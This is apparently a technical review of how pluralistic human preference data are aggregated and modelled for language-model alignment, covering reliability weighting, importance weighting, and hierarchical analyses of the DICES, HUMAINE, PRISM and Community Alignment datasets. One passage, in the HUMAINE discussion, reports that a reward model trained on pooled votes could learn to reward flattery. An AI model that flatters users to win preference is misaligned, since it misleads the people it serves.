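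If several people judge each comparison, the average reward can be recovered exactly, but much of the data goes unused. Suppose a panel of four people from the majority and one from the minority judges every comparison. When all five agree, the odds that they agree on A are exp(4 × 0.5 − 4) = exp(−2), and this exponent is five times the average gap of −0.4. Training only on the unanimous comparisons, and adjusting for the factor of five, therefore recovers the average reward. But this panel would be unanimous only 2.3% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any DPO-style loss that recovers the best model for average reward must discard every comparison on which annotators disagree.

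They tested the unanimous-label method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with three types of simulated user, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model. These figures don't account for the extra labelling, because the researchers resampled the three types' choices on each comparison until all three agreed.

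It is usually more practical to fit a separate score for each group, average the scores, and relabel the data with the result. This also separates the weight for how well a group's view is known from the weight for how much it should count. A hierarchical model can estimate the groups' scores with whatever pooling the data justify, and the developer then chooses each group's share of the average.

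### Importance weighting

A group's share of the labels is often smaller than its share of users. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each label's loss by its group's target share divided by that group's share of the data. Suppose a group supplied 20 of 1,000 labels and the developer wants it to count for 20% of the total instead of 2%. Each of its labels gets a weight of 0.20/0.02 = 10, and each of the other 980 gets 0.80/0.98 ≈ 0.816.

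The cost is extra noise. Survey statisticians measure it with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would give an average with the same variance:

effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (20 × 10² + 980 × 0.816²) ≈ 377.

If about 60% of labels favour one response, weighting the group up to its target share raises the standard error of the overall figure from 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. The group's 20 labels account for three-quarters of the resulting variance. If the group had supplied 100 of the 1,000 labels, the same target would leave an effective sample of 900. These figures hold only if each label comes from a different person.

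Counting each of the group's labels ten times gives the developer an estimate of a different quantity, in which the group counts for 20%. It adds no information about the group's views, so the estimate of the group's own preference rate is the same as before, with a standard error of 11 points.

A developer can easily make this mistake in a hierarchical model by putting the weights into the loss used to estimate group offsets. The model then treats 20 labels as 200. With k = 23, Z rises from 0.47 to 0.90, and the expected squared error of the group's estimate increases by about 75%. The shares belong in the final average, after the model has estimated each group's scores from the unweighted labels.

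Importance weighting doesn't turn Borda count into average reward either. If the minority in the worked case supplied only 2% of the labels, A would win 61% of comparisons. Weighting the minority back up to 20% returns A's share to 50.2%, so A still wins.

### When dissent looks like error

Reliability weighting is meant to reduce noise, but it can also change the groups' shares without anyone having decided to. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that each comparison has one true preference and that annotator k reports it correctly with probability η. If the model currently gives probability p to the reported choice, its confidence in the label is

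w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].

The method sets each annotator's η to their average w, retrains the model with the new confidences, and repeats.

A hypothetical low-income student labels only questions about paying for college and always picks the answer with grant information. In the earlier example, 24% of all labels favoured that answer, so p is 0.24. If η starts at 0.9, the value Cao and colleagues use, confidence in the student's labels is 74% after one round. Further rounds reduce it to 47%, 22%, 8% and 3% if the model's predictions stay fixed. Once confidence is below 50%, training treats each label mainly as evidence for the opposite choice, so the chatbot learns from this student's labels to leave out grant information.

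A student who mostly labelled everyday prompts, and agreed with other people on them, would keep a high reliability score, so the student's few dissenting labels would count almost fully. The risk of having dissent discounted is greatest for people recruited to judge contested questions, and those are the people a developer would recruit to learn where a small group differs.

On the MultiPref data, Cao and colleagues found a large group of annotators with high reliability and a tail with low weights. Their method raised Llama-3-8B's score from 36.7% to 41.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where another language model judges the answers. This is a useful gain in general quality, but a single AI judge doesn't represent the groups in the tail, so we can't tell from the score whether the method removed careless labels or minority views.

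Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, also give less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree. With equally reliable annotators and their scaling constant set to 1, a 3–2 vote gets about 58% of the weight of a unanimous one. Their method drops comparisons that it infers to be ties, and on MultiPref the share of ties rose from 12% under simple voting to 29%. A question on which groups disagree may well be dropped. Huang and colleagues found that the lowest reliability scores belonged mainly to people who had given very few labels, too few for a stable estimate. In these cases the method treats a lack of evidence about a person as a sign that they are unreliable. Partial pooling of the reliability scores would help.

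A newer method weights each comparison instead of each person. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) leave a label at full weight unless the model clearly contradicts it. They fine-tuned a small language model on data in which they had reversed 10–30% of the labels at random. A reward model scored its answers above those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels 53–55% of the time. Yet only a quarter to a half of the labels that the method flagged had been reversed. Random reversals are also easier to handle than reversals that follow a pattern. Luo and colleagues note that patterned reversals can pull the initial fit in the wrong direction even when they are a minority, and the method may then stay there. A minority view also produces labels that differ from the majority's in a consistent pattern, although these labels are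 not mistakes.

They also prove a limit on how well a developer can tell from a single label whether the annotator reported the preference or its reverse. Even if the developer knows the true score gap d exactly, and both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)). For a response that people prefer 76% of the time, the error rate is 24%. Estimating partial reliability requires repeated labels or some further structure.

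Several kinds of data could separate dissent from carelessness:

- **Repeated questions.** A student who picks the grant answer 80% of the time will give the same answer twice in 68% of repeats. Someone guessing at random will do so in 50%.
- **Overlap within a group.** Two such students will also agree with each other 68% of the time, and two guessers 50%.
- **Other topics.** Carelessness should show up everywhere, including on questions with checkable answers. A minority view should be concentrated on certain topics.

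A hierarchical model with a slope for each rater's consistency and an offset for each group on each topic can use all three at once. A consistent dissenter gets a steep slope and an unusual offset, while a careless rater gets a shallow slope.

Members of a group can agree because they share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that their view is a considered one. *Multi-annotator Deep Learning* (Herde, Huseljic and Sick, 2023) gives the example of eight people labelling a picture of a jaguar, most of whom call it a leopard. Its method gives more weight to annotators whose answers are less correlated with other people's, so that a large group making the same error can't simply outvote a few experts. Preference questions have no correct answer to check, as a zoologist could check the animal's species, and reducing a large group's weight because its members agree moves the result toward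 equal weight per group.

For that reason Coyne advises against validating a representative panel by how well its members agree with one another or with the developer. A developer can still use factual questions and repeated items to screen for carelessness. MultiPref records several judgements per comparison and who gave them, so a developer can do some checks on agreement between people. PRISM lacks these overlapping judgements, so a developer would have to ask new annotators to judge some of its conversations.

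## Multilevel studies of who judges what

Two research teams have fitted hierarchical Bayesian models to large collections of human judgements about chatbots. The first studied who calls a chatbot's reply unsafe. It gave each pairing of race with another trait its own effect, so East Asian women could differ from what their race and gender separately predict. The second studied who prefers which chatbot, and assumed that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add up.

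### Safety ratings from 252 people

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, studied 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Over three phases, 252 raters gave 101,286 ratings, about 400 each. The first two phases covered the same 990 conversations, with raters in the US and India. In the third, 104 American raters each rated all of the remaining 350. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the public version of these data.

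Raters answered 16 to 25 questions about the chatbot's last reply, on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation. The whole rating was Unsafe if any answer was "unsafe", Unsure if none was "unsafe" but at least one was "unsure", and Safe otherwise. The researchers removed 31 raters as unreliable. One warning sign was unusually frequent disagreement with other raters, which a sincere dissenter could also show, but the researchers inspected each suspicious record by hand before removing anyone.

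The model gives each rating a hidden score:

score = conversation effect + rater effect + trait effects + noise.

The rating is Safe if the score is below one threshold, Unsafe if it is above a second, and Unsure in between. The noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, so the other effects are measured in standard deviations of the noise. A shift of 0.5 would raise the share of conversations a rater calls unsafe from 10% to 22%.

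The null version has only conversation and rater effects. The additive version adds race, gender, age, education and phase. The intersectional version also adds effects for race combined with each of the other four. All three estimate how much raters and conversations vary, and partially pool their effects. The trait effects instead have a wide prior whose spread the researchers fixed in advance, so data from some groups don't help determine how far to shrink the others.

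### Race, gender and age

Women's scores were 0.24 higher than men's among White raters and 0.69 higher among South Asian raters. Among East Asian raters, women's scores were 0.52 lower, meaning that they reported fewer problems than men. If men in each group called 10% of conversations unsafe, White women would call 15% unsafe, South Asian women 28% and East Asian women 4%.

The evidence for these differences is moderate. The gap is 0.77 lower among East Asian raters than among White raters, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 1.46. It is 0.45 higher among South Asian raters than among White raters, but that interval runs from −0.14 to 1.04 and so includes zero. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that a prior learned from all eight racial categories would shrink both differences by a third to a half.

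With the other traits held fixed, Homan and colleagues' additive model puts South Asian raters 1.12 above White raters (0.78 to 1.48) and East Asian raters 0.64 below them (0.27 to 1.01). These estimates are evidence against their conclusion that race affects ratings only in combination with other factors. The effect of race seems to vanish in their intersectional model because the coefficient labelled "South Asian" there compares South Asian and White raters only among college-educated men in the first phase.

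The South Asian effect also does not isolate race. *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, reports 92 South Asian raters in India and five in the US, so the effect largely measures where people live. The preprint reports that South Asian raters reacted far more strongly than White raters to the conversations in the third phase. All the raters in that phase were American, so this finding rests on five people at most.

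Age had a clearer effect. Among White raters, the youngest cohort (Gen Z) scored 0.61 higher than the oldest (Gen X and above). If the oldest called 10% of conversations unsafe, the youngest would call 25% unsafe. (The direction is reversed in one passage of the preprint, but its plots and discussion match the one given here.) The age gap seemed smaller among East Asian and Black raters, at 0.28 and 0.22, though the differences from White raters could be chance. On the conversations that experts had also rated for severity, the gap was 0.85 for White raters and 0.13 for East Asian raters, a difference well beyond chance.

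Individuals varied more than most of these groups did. Among people with the same recorded traits, the rater effect had a standard deviation of about 0.8.

### Ten Indigenous raters and seven others

The dataset includes ten raters who identified as Indigenous, a category that covers American Indian, Alaska Native, Mexican Indigenous, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people. In the additive model they score 0.82 above White raters, with an interval from 0.21 to 1.44. Most of that width comes from the small number of raters. Individuals vary with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the average of ten has a margin of error of about 0.5, however many conversations each person rates.

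The intersectional model splits the ten Indigenous raters again by gender, age and education. Homan and colleagues call it striking that Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were "3.12 times more likely" to report unsafe content, with an interval from 0.79 to 15.71. These figures are exponentials of the model's coefficients. The model uses a normal curve rather than a logistic one, so 3.12 is not a ratio of odds or of probabilities. Before exponentiation, the estimate is 1.14, with an interval from −0.23 to 2.75. If college-educated Indigenous raters called 10% of conversations unsafe, that interval would put the rate for the less educated ones anywhere between 7% and 93%. Comparing one or two people with the other eight or nine would give an interval about this wide.

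The prior also matters when the data are this thin. For combinations that no rater belonged to, such as Black and nonbinary, the published intervals reflect the prior alone and run from about −3.2 to 3.2. (That range matches a Student's t distribution with a scale of 1. The paper gives the scale as 2.5, which would produce intervals of about ±8.) A rough calculation suggests that the estimate for the Indigenous education effect would be near 1.8 without the prior.

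A learned prior would probably shrink the Indigenous estimate much further. The model has seven such education effects, one for each racial category other than White. The Indigenous estimate is the largest, but the seven differ from one another by about as much as chance would produce. A credibility calculation would therefore put the between-group variance near zero and pull this estimate most of the way back to the average. As with the five groups of 12 labels, a variance estimate near zero wouldn't prove that the groups agree.

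A more basic problem with the "Other" category is that its members share no trait that would help to predict what another member thinks, so even a precise estimate for them would be of little use. The category combines four Middle Eastern or North African raters, two who preferred not to give their race, and one who chose "Other". The preprint describes these seven as 2.6 times more likely than White raters not to answer Safe, and calls the difference robust. On the original scale, however, the difference is 0.96, with an interval from −0.12 to 2.11, which includes zero, and it is 0.51 in the additive model.

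### How much the demographic terms improve the fit

Homan and colleagues compare their models by expected log predictive density (ELPD). For each rating, they estimate the probability that a model would give it if fitted to all the other ratings, then add up the logarithms of these probabilities. A higher total means better predictions.

| Model | ELPD | Gain over the previous model |
| --- | --- | --- |
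| Null | −56,412 | |
| Additive | −47,374 | 9,038 |
| Intersectional | −47,349 | 25 |

The null and additive models almost certainly used different rows of data, which could be why the first gain looks enormous. Forty-four raters did not report their race, and the demographic models have no coefficient for them. These seem to be mostly Indian raters from the second phase. Raters in India supplied half of that phase's ratings, yet the published interval for South Asian raters in the phase is the same as for combinations with no raters. That half is 16% of the whole dataset, and the additive model's total is 16% closer to zero than the null model's. Dropping those rows would explain the entire gain.

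A gain of that size would be surprising anyway, because every rater already has an individual effect in the model. Knowing that a strict rater is also young therefore adds almost nothing to the prediction of their next rating.

The additive and intersectional models use the same traits, so their comparison is probably fair. A gain of 25 over some 85,000 ratings raises the typical probability given to a held-out rating by about 0.03%. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that the two models have "roughly the same predictive power". But this test measures how well the models predict another rating from a rater already in the data. To find out whether race-by-gender effects help predict new people's ratings, the researchers would have to hold out whole raters.

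A method that needs no prior also provides evidence for combined effects. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divides the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a value of 1 means that the group has no distinctive view. It then shuffles the demographic profiles among raters, keeping each person's ratings together, to see how often chance produces a value as extreme. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images with equal numbers of raters in every combination of traits, used this index and reports 1.03 for Gen Z raters as a whole and a statistically significant 1.38 for Black Gen Z raters.

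### One conversation against the average

A group's average strictness may not reflect how it judges a particular conversation. In one DICES conversation, a user writes "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Yet across all conversations, the additive model shows no clear difference between Black and White raters. Older raters were also stricter than younger ones about this conversation, although they were more lenient overall.

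With so few raters, chance would produce a gap this large in several of the 350 conversations even if the two groups did not differ in their underlying views. The history of lynching gives a good reason to think this gap is real. Separating real gaps from noise would require race effects that vary by conversation or topic, with a learned variance. Homan and colleagues mention such terms but do not include them in their main models.

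### HUMAINE: 23,404 people and 28 models

In HUMAINE, a public leaderboard, people talk to two anonymous models side by side on any topic, then choose a winner or declare a tie on each of four specific qualities and overall. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, analyse data from 23,404 people in the US and UK who compared 28 models. Most made one comparison.

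*HUMAINE* (2025) recruited people in 22 strata defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation, with a target of about 1,000 people per stratum. One person could count toward several strata, such as young Americans and Democrats.

The analysis extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties. Each model has a baseline skill θ, plus an offset u for a given participant:

u = age offset + ethnicity offset + politics offset.

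The advantage of model A over model B for that participant is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3,

where dividing by √3 keeps the three offsets together on the same scale as one. The probabilities of the three outcomes are

P(A wins) = exp(η)/S, P(tie) = ν/S, P(B wins) = exp(−η)/S,

with S = exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν. The parameter ν sets how common ties are. If ν is zero, this becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry rule with a score gap of 2η.

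Participants declared ties in 10% of overall judgements and 65% of judgements about trust, ethics and safety. For the overall question, ν is about 0.22, and an advantage of 0.2 gives A a 54% chance of winning, B a 36% chance and a tie a 10% chance. For trust, ν is about 3.7, and the same advantage gives A a 21% chance, B 14% and a tie 64%. A comparison about trust therefore provides much less information about which model people prefer.

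### The prior and the census adjustment

The offsets for each trait follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, which the model estimates separately for age, ethnicity and politics. The prior on τ is exponential with a mean of 1/12. At that value, belonging to a particular age group would typically move an evenly matched contest by about three percentage points. The prior gives a 5% chance that τ exceeds 0.25, at which typical shifts would be eight or nine points.

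Each trait has only a few groups, which would normally make τ hard to estimate. HUMAINE largely avoids this problem because every group has an offset for each of 28 models, so even a few age groups provide many examples of how far age groups differ. A developer with few annotator groups could do the same by estimating one τ from many questions or types of response.

The offsets for each trait average zero across its groups, so θ describes a population in which all the groups are equally large. Petrova and colleagues then adjust it to match the real population:

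population skill = θ + (sum over traits and groups of census share × offset)/√3.

τ controls how much weight the model gives a group's own votes, and the census share controls how much the group counts in the leaderboard. The formula averages scores instead of probabilities, but this makes little difference when the offsets are so small. Like any poststratification, it can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as those between people who take paid online studies and everyone else.

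### What a shift of 2.8 ranks means

Model rankings differed most by age. Petrova and colleagues compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank, and found an average difference of 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models.

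Some of this movement is noise. Each stratum has between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or only five to seven for each of the 378 possible pairs of models. Bradley–Terry fits one score per model, and each model appears in at least 130 comparisons per stratum on average, so the scores are less noisy than the counts per pair suggest. Even so, a raw win rate from 130 comparisons has a standard error of about four percentage points, and many models in the middle of the table are closer than that. Partial pooling reduces the noise, but the rank shifts are reported without an estimate of how much shift chance alone would produce. Shuffling participants' demographic profiles, as Prabhakaran and colleagues do, would provide one. The strata for ethnicity and politics are about as large as those for age, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why age stands out.

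Ranks also exaggerate small differences in preference. If the models' win rates were spread evenly from 40% to 60%, a shift of two percentage points would move a model almost three places.

Later data support this reading. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models up to June 2026, reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in how individuals judge. It still finds that some models rank three or four places higher in one country than in the other, so small differences in individual preferences can add up to visible shifts in the rankings.

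The 2026 paper's three researchers work for Prolific, which recruits paid research participants, including those in the study, so they have an interest in showing that careful demographic sampling matters. In a later report, Prolific calls demographics a mostly empty proxy for what makes people differ, but the report also promotes the company's next study, on psychological traits.

### Interactions or none

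| | Homan and colleagues | Petrova and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement | Whether one reply is safe | Which of two models is better |
| People | 252 | 23,404 |
| Judgements per person | About 400 | About one comparison |
| Individual rater effects | Yes | No |
| Prior on group effects | Fixed and wide | Spread learned for each trait |
| Combined traits | Race with each other trait | None |

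Homan and colleagues have plenty of data on each person but too few people to measure most combinations. They recommend that future studies recruit more raters and, if money is short, ask each rater to do less. HUMAINE has enough people to estimate many combinations, but its model completely pools the interactions by fixing them all at zero.

Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption using tie rates. They predicted the rate for each combination of two traits by adding the traits' separate effects, which left 7–50% of the variation between combinations unexplained. The largest discrepancy was 8.5 percentage points, for politics and ethnicity in the UK. But one of those combinations, Black supporters of Reform UK, has only 26 observations, so its tie rate has a standard error of about six points. In the US, the average discrepancy was at most one point, about what chance would produce with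 the typical 400 to 650 observations per combination.

The test also does not check the main assumption, because people can declare ties equally often while preferring different models. A model's popularity among older Black participants could differ from the additive prediction without changing their tie rate.

Petrova and colleagues left interactions out partly to avoid overfitting, especially for combinations of three traits, where 47% of cells have fewer than 100 observations. A learned prior would reduce that risk by shrinking the interactions nearly to zero if they were mostly noise. The researchers suggest this as future work, and their dataset looks large enough for two-way combinations.

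### From ratings to training

Neither team trained a language model on its results. The safety ratings would be most useful for a filter that blocks replies above a fixed level of risk, and a filter fitted to stricter raters would block more. In preference training, a group's strictness would have no effect, because an offset that is the same for every response cancels out when responses are compared.

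Only effects that vary with the content would matter there. Homan and colleagues report such an effect for Indigenous raters, whose estimated chance of answering Unsafe rises from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extremely harmful ones. The chance for White raters rises by 11 percentage points. This suggests that a small group may care more than others about avoiding serious harm, but the result again comes from ten people. It also doesn't show which of two similar replies they would choose.

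HUMAINE's comparisons are closer to preference labels, but it scores whole models. A developer can learn from the scores that older users like a model less, but not which responses put them off. Outside developers can't easily find out, because Prolific withholds the conversations to stop companies from tuning models to the leaderboard. PRISM, by contrast, links people's ratings to the text of the responses.

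In Prolific's analysis of the conversations, an AI judge scored each response for flattery. A response's odds of winning were 33% higher for each standard deviation by which it was more flattering than the other response. The increase fell to 12% after accounting for each model's overall strength, because flattering responses came disproportionately from particular models. A reward model trained on the raw, pooled votes could therefore learn to reward flattery more than twice as strongly as people do when choosing between equally strong models.

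## Preference datasets: group differences and individual differences

Unlike HUMAINE, two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, link each person's choices to the text of the responses.

### Who judged what

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They aimed for census-matched samples of at least 300 people each from the US and the UK, and ran 33 smaller national studies for the rest of the world. Each participant was asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial where they live. In each conversation, up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

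*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a preference dataset with annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The annotators choose the best of four responses to each prompt. They write some of the prompts themselves, and the researchers set the others so that many people judge the same responses.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
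| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts judged by at least ten people | None | 2,582 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| People in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 473 (US and UK) | 2,215 (all five countries) |

The shared prompts let a developer separate disagreement between people from differences between prompts. But ten people per prompt is very few for studying a small group. If a group makes up 5% of annotators, ten people chosen at random will include none of its members 60% of the time. Estimating the group's view therefore requires pooling across prompts, even in the larger dataset.

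### Differences by country, trait and topic

In PRISM, people's traits are related to what they ask about. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and estimated how each trait changed the chance of choosing each topic. Of these estimates, 11% were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For instance, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. A group's average rating therefore partly reflects the topics its members picked.

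Groups also ranked the 21 models differently. One small Llama model placed seven ranks lower in Asia than overall, and a small Mistral model placed seven ranks higher in Africa. But rankings from random samples of 100 people were noisy too, and the top ten models differed little. The groups for Asia and Africa are probably not much larger than 100 people, so some of each shift is likely due to chance.

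The same researchers simulated letting a panel choose one model for everyone in the US. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population rated lower, because of noise that adding panellists would reduce. Panels of 100 white people chose models with a higher average rating across the whole population than representative panels did, but non-white people were worse off. Adding more white panellists would not fix that, because the panel would still leave out non-white people's ratings. Any choice of a single model left many people preferring another, since even the most popular model was a person's top choice among four only 45% of the time.

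To compare countries, Zhang and colleagues separately surveyed 3,000 people in each of Community Alignment's five countries. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and showed each person 20 prompts with four responses each. Most response sets varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first, traditional versus secular-rational values, contrasts religion and tradition with reason and social change. The second, survival versus self-expression values, contrasts economic and physical security with individual autonomy.

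People within each country differed widely on both dimensions, but there was no significant variation between countries. Earlier, a between-group variance of zero estimated from five groups of 12 labels meant very little. Here each country's average rests on 3,000 people, so the differences between these five countries on these prompts must be small. (Five countries are still too few to show how much countries in general differ.)

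### Preferences that nobody could express

For the survey's main finding, the researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used another model to place the answers on the two dimensions. In English, almost all the answers leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the models' lowest scores on both dimensions.

The 41% is rough because it describes people's average tendencies, and each average is based on about seven choices per dimension, or fewer after the researchers excluded choices of a default response. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who picked at random would typically land 0.15 or more from the midpoint. Some of the apparent spread between people is therefore sampling noise. Partial pooling would pull individual scores toward the middle before anyone counted how many of them the models match.

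Zhang and colleagues also report a result that does not depend on those scores. When they drew four responses independently from a model, as dataset builders usually do, an average of only 15% of the sets included a response with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values.

This limits what any later analysis can recover. In an example from the paper, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like an answer that affirms their faith, and others prefer a secular one. Suppose the annotators see only two secular answers, A and B. The Bradley–Terry loss then depends on r(A) − r(B) but not on r(C), the score of the religious answer, so every value of r(C) fits the labels equally well. Giving a religious group's labels ten times the weight would not change this, because those labels also compare only A and B.

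A hierarchical model has the same difficulty. In the earlier notation, the model multiplies the group's offset for religious content, δ, by d, which is 0 when neither answer is religious. The labels therefore leave the prior on δ unchanged, and the estimate stays at the prior mean of zero. A developer who reads only the point estimate will conclude that the group is like everyone else. A real reward model might generalize from other prompts where religious content varied, but those prompts are also rare under ordinary sampling.

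In the 12-label example, suppose a label is informative only if the set includes a traditional response. At 15% coverage, the group has on average 1.8 informative labels, and with k = 23 its credibility falls from 0.34 to 0.07.

### Negatively correlated sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, which means generating the candidates together so that including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask one model for four responses "that represent diverse values". This raised the coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although they named neither in the instruction. In the example above, 60% coverage would give the group about seven informative labels and a Z of 0.24.

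The researchers tested the effect on training with PRISM's opening prompts and three sets of candidate responses: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. An AI judge picked the response closer to a given value, such as traditional values. The researchers then trained models on the judge's choices, and the same judge compared the trained models' answers with those of the original models. With either of the first two sets, the trained models won about half the time, as if training had taught them nothing about the value. With the negatively correlated samples, they won roughly 70–90% of the time.

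The simulated annotator applied the same preference consistently on every prompt, so these figures are better than a developer should expect from real people. The three datasets can still be compared, because only their candidate responses differed. Using 21 models instead of one barely helped, because the models tended to give similar kinds of answers.

Asking for diverse values may not produce the contrast that matters to a group. For the low-income students, the developer would have to request one answer that mentions the Pell Grant and one that leaves it out. The Borda count also depends on which responses are compared, so adding many unusual responses to one pooled fit may accidentally change how ordinary responses rank. Fitting scores separately for each group and then averaging them mostly avoids this.

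### How much recorded traits explain

Grouping people by a recorded trait helps only if the trait predicts their judgements. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and recorded ten demographic traits and three psychological factors for each rater. The traits and factors explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between them. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%.

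These percentages are shares of the total variance. Most of that variance lies between prompts, where a rater's traits could not explain it. If lasting differences between raters made up a fifth of the total, then 2.3% of the total would be about 12% of the variance between raters.

But chance could produce that much. Thirteen random numbers attached to each of 100 people would explain about 13% of the differences between those people's averages. The 24 terms in the interaction model would explain about 24% by chance, or 5% of the total, and more because the researchers chose them from a larger pool for their fit. The researchers call nearly all of these terms significant, but the trait models they describe have an intercept for each prompt and none for each rater, so the models treat 150 ratings from one person like ratings from 150 people.

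The evidence that individuals differ in stable ways is stronger. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 20 points, compared with 25 when it saw everyone's average ratings instead. Part of this gain may come from learning how strict each person is, and strictness would cancel out when a person compares two responses.

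Other data suggest that how much a trait matters depends heavily on the question. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports how Americans of different political ideologies labelled posts about elections. Ideology explains about 7% of the variance in whether they labelled a post as speculation, 3% for hate speech and 0.4% for conspiracy. These figures are the squares of the paper's measure of association, Cramér's V, which give the share of variance explained when a label is yes-or-no. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), where people mark answers for correctness, differences between annotators account for only 1.1% of the variance, so no trait could explain more. Xu and Jurgens draw a similar distinction in their survey between socially charged tasks, such as judging toxicity, and tasks such as judging whether two words are similar, where demographic traits do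 not consistently explain disagreement.

How much country matters also depends on what people are asked. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the answers of ten language models with those of 50,116 people in the European Social Survey. Country explained about as much of the variation in how closely people matched the models as 15 social traits combined. Community Alignment's survey found only small differences between countries, but it asked people which reply to an everyday prompt they liked, while the European Social Survey asked directly about their values and opinions. Both findings can hold, because people in two countries can disagree about religion, for example, and still like the same reply.

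A recorded trait probably explains at most a few percent of the variation in typical judgements, except on questions that touch on the trait directly. Differences between individuals account for much more, as Homan and colleagues found for safety ratings and Prolific found for HUMAINE.

### What a small between-group variance does to Z

In the running example, the variance is 0.01 between groups and 0.05 between people in the same group, so the trait explains 17% of the variance between people. The evidence above suggests that many real traits explain less. The next table keeps the total variance at 0.06 and reduces the trait's share, with one label per person.

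| Share of differences between people that the trait explains | Standard deviation of group rates | k | Z with 12 people | Z with 1,200 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17% | 10 points | 23 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 5.5 points | 79 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 2% | 3.5 points | 199 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 2.4 points | 399 | 0.03 | 0.75 |

At 2%, a group's 12 labels have almost no influence on its estimate. That is reasonable if the 2% figure is right, because the population average then predicts the group average well. But it predicts individual members poorly, because they differ from one another as much as people in general do. Four labels from one member on similar prompts give that member's own rate a credibility of 0.57. When a trait explains little and individuals differ a lot, labels are more useful for adapting the system to each person than to each group.

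Using one τ² for every topic can give a small group too little weight on the topics where groups differ. Suppose the between-group variance is 0.05 on one topic in fifty and zero on the rest. The average is 0.001, which gives 12 labels a Z of 0.05, but the right Z on the topic where the groups differ is 0.76. A developer who finds that income explains 1% of the variation across a whole dataset has learned very little about how income affects preferences about the Pell Grant. The group-by-topic offsets described earlier address this problem.

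### Language models as stand-ins for a group

When real labels are scarce, some developers use demographic prompting, which means asking a language model how a person with certain traits would answer. In credibility theory, the model's prediction could serve as the complement.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested the idea on 1,000 people from the World Values Survey. They asked seven models 55 survey questions, with and without a profile giving traits such as the person's age, education and occupation. The profile raised the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's own for five of the seven models. For GPT-5.1, it rose from 0.58 to 0.61.

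Zhong and colleagues then counted how often a model's answers were closer to the typical answers of a person's group than the person's real answers were. This was true for 81% of people with GPT-5.1, and the highest rate was 83%. Answers from another member of the same group would be closer about half the time. They call this stereotyping. A good statistical estimate would do the same with the same information, because the group's average is the best guess about a person when only their profile is known. The model's prediction could therefore be a sensible complement for estimating the group's average and still describe any member poorly.

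Replacing the profile with a conversation reduced the pull toward the group, to 32% for GPT-5.1. Most models also matched people's answers slightly less well than they did with a profile. A rate below 50% may therefore reflect more errors by the model, since random errors also move answers away from the group's centre.

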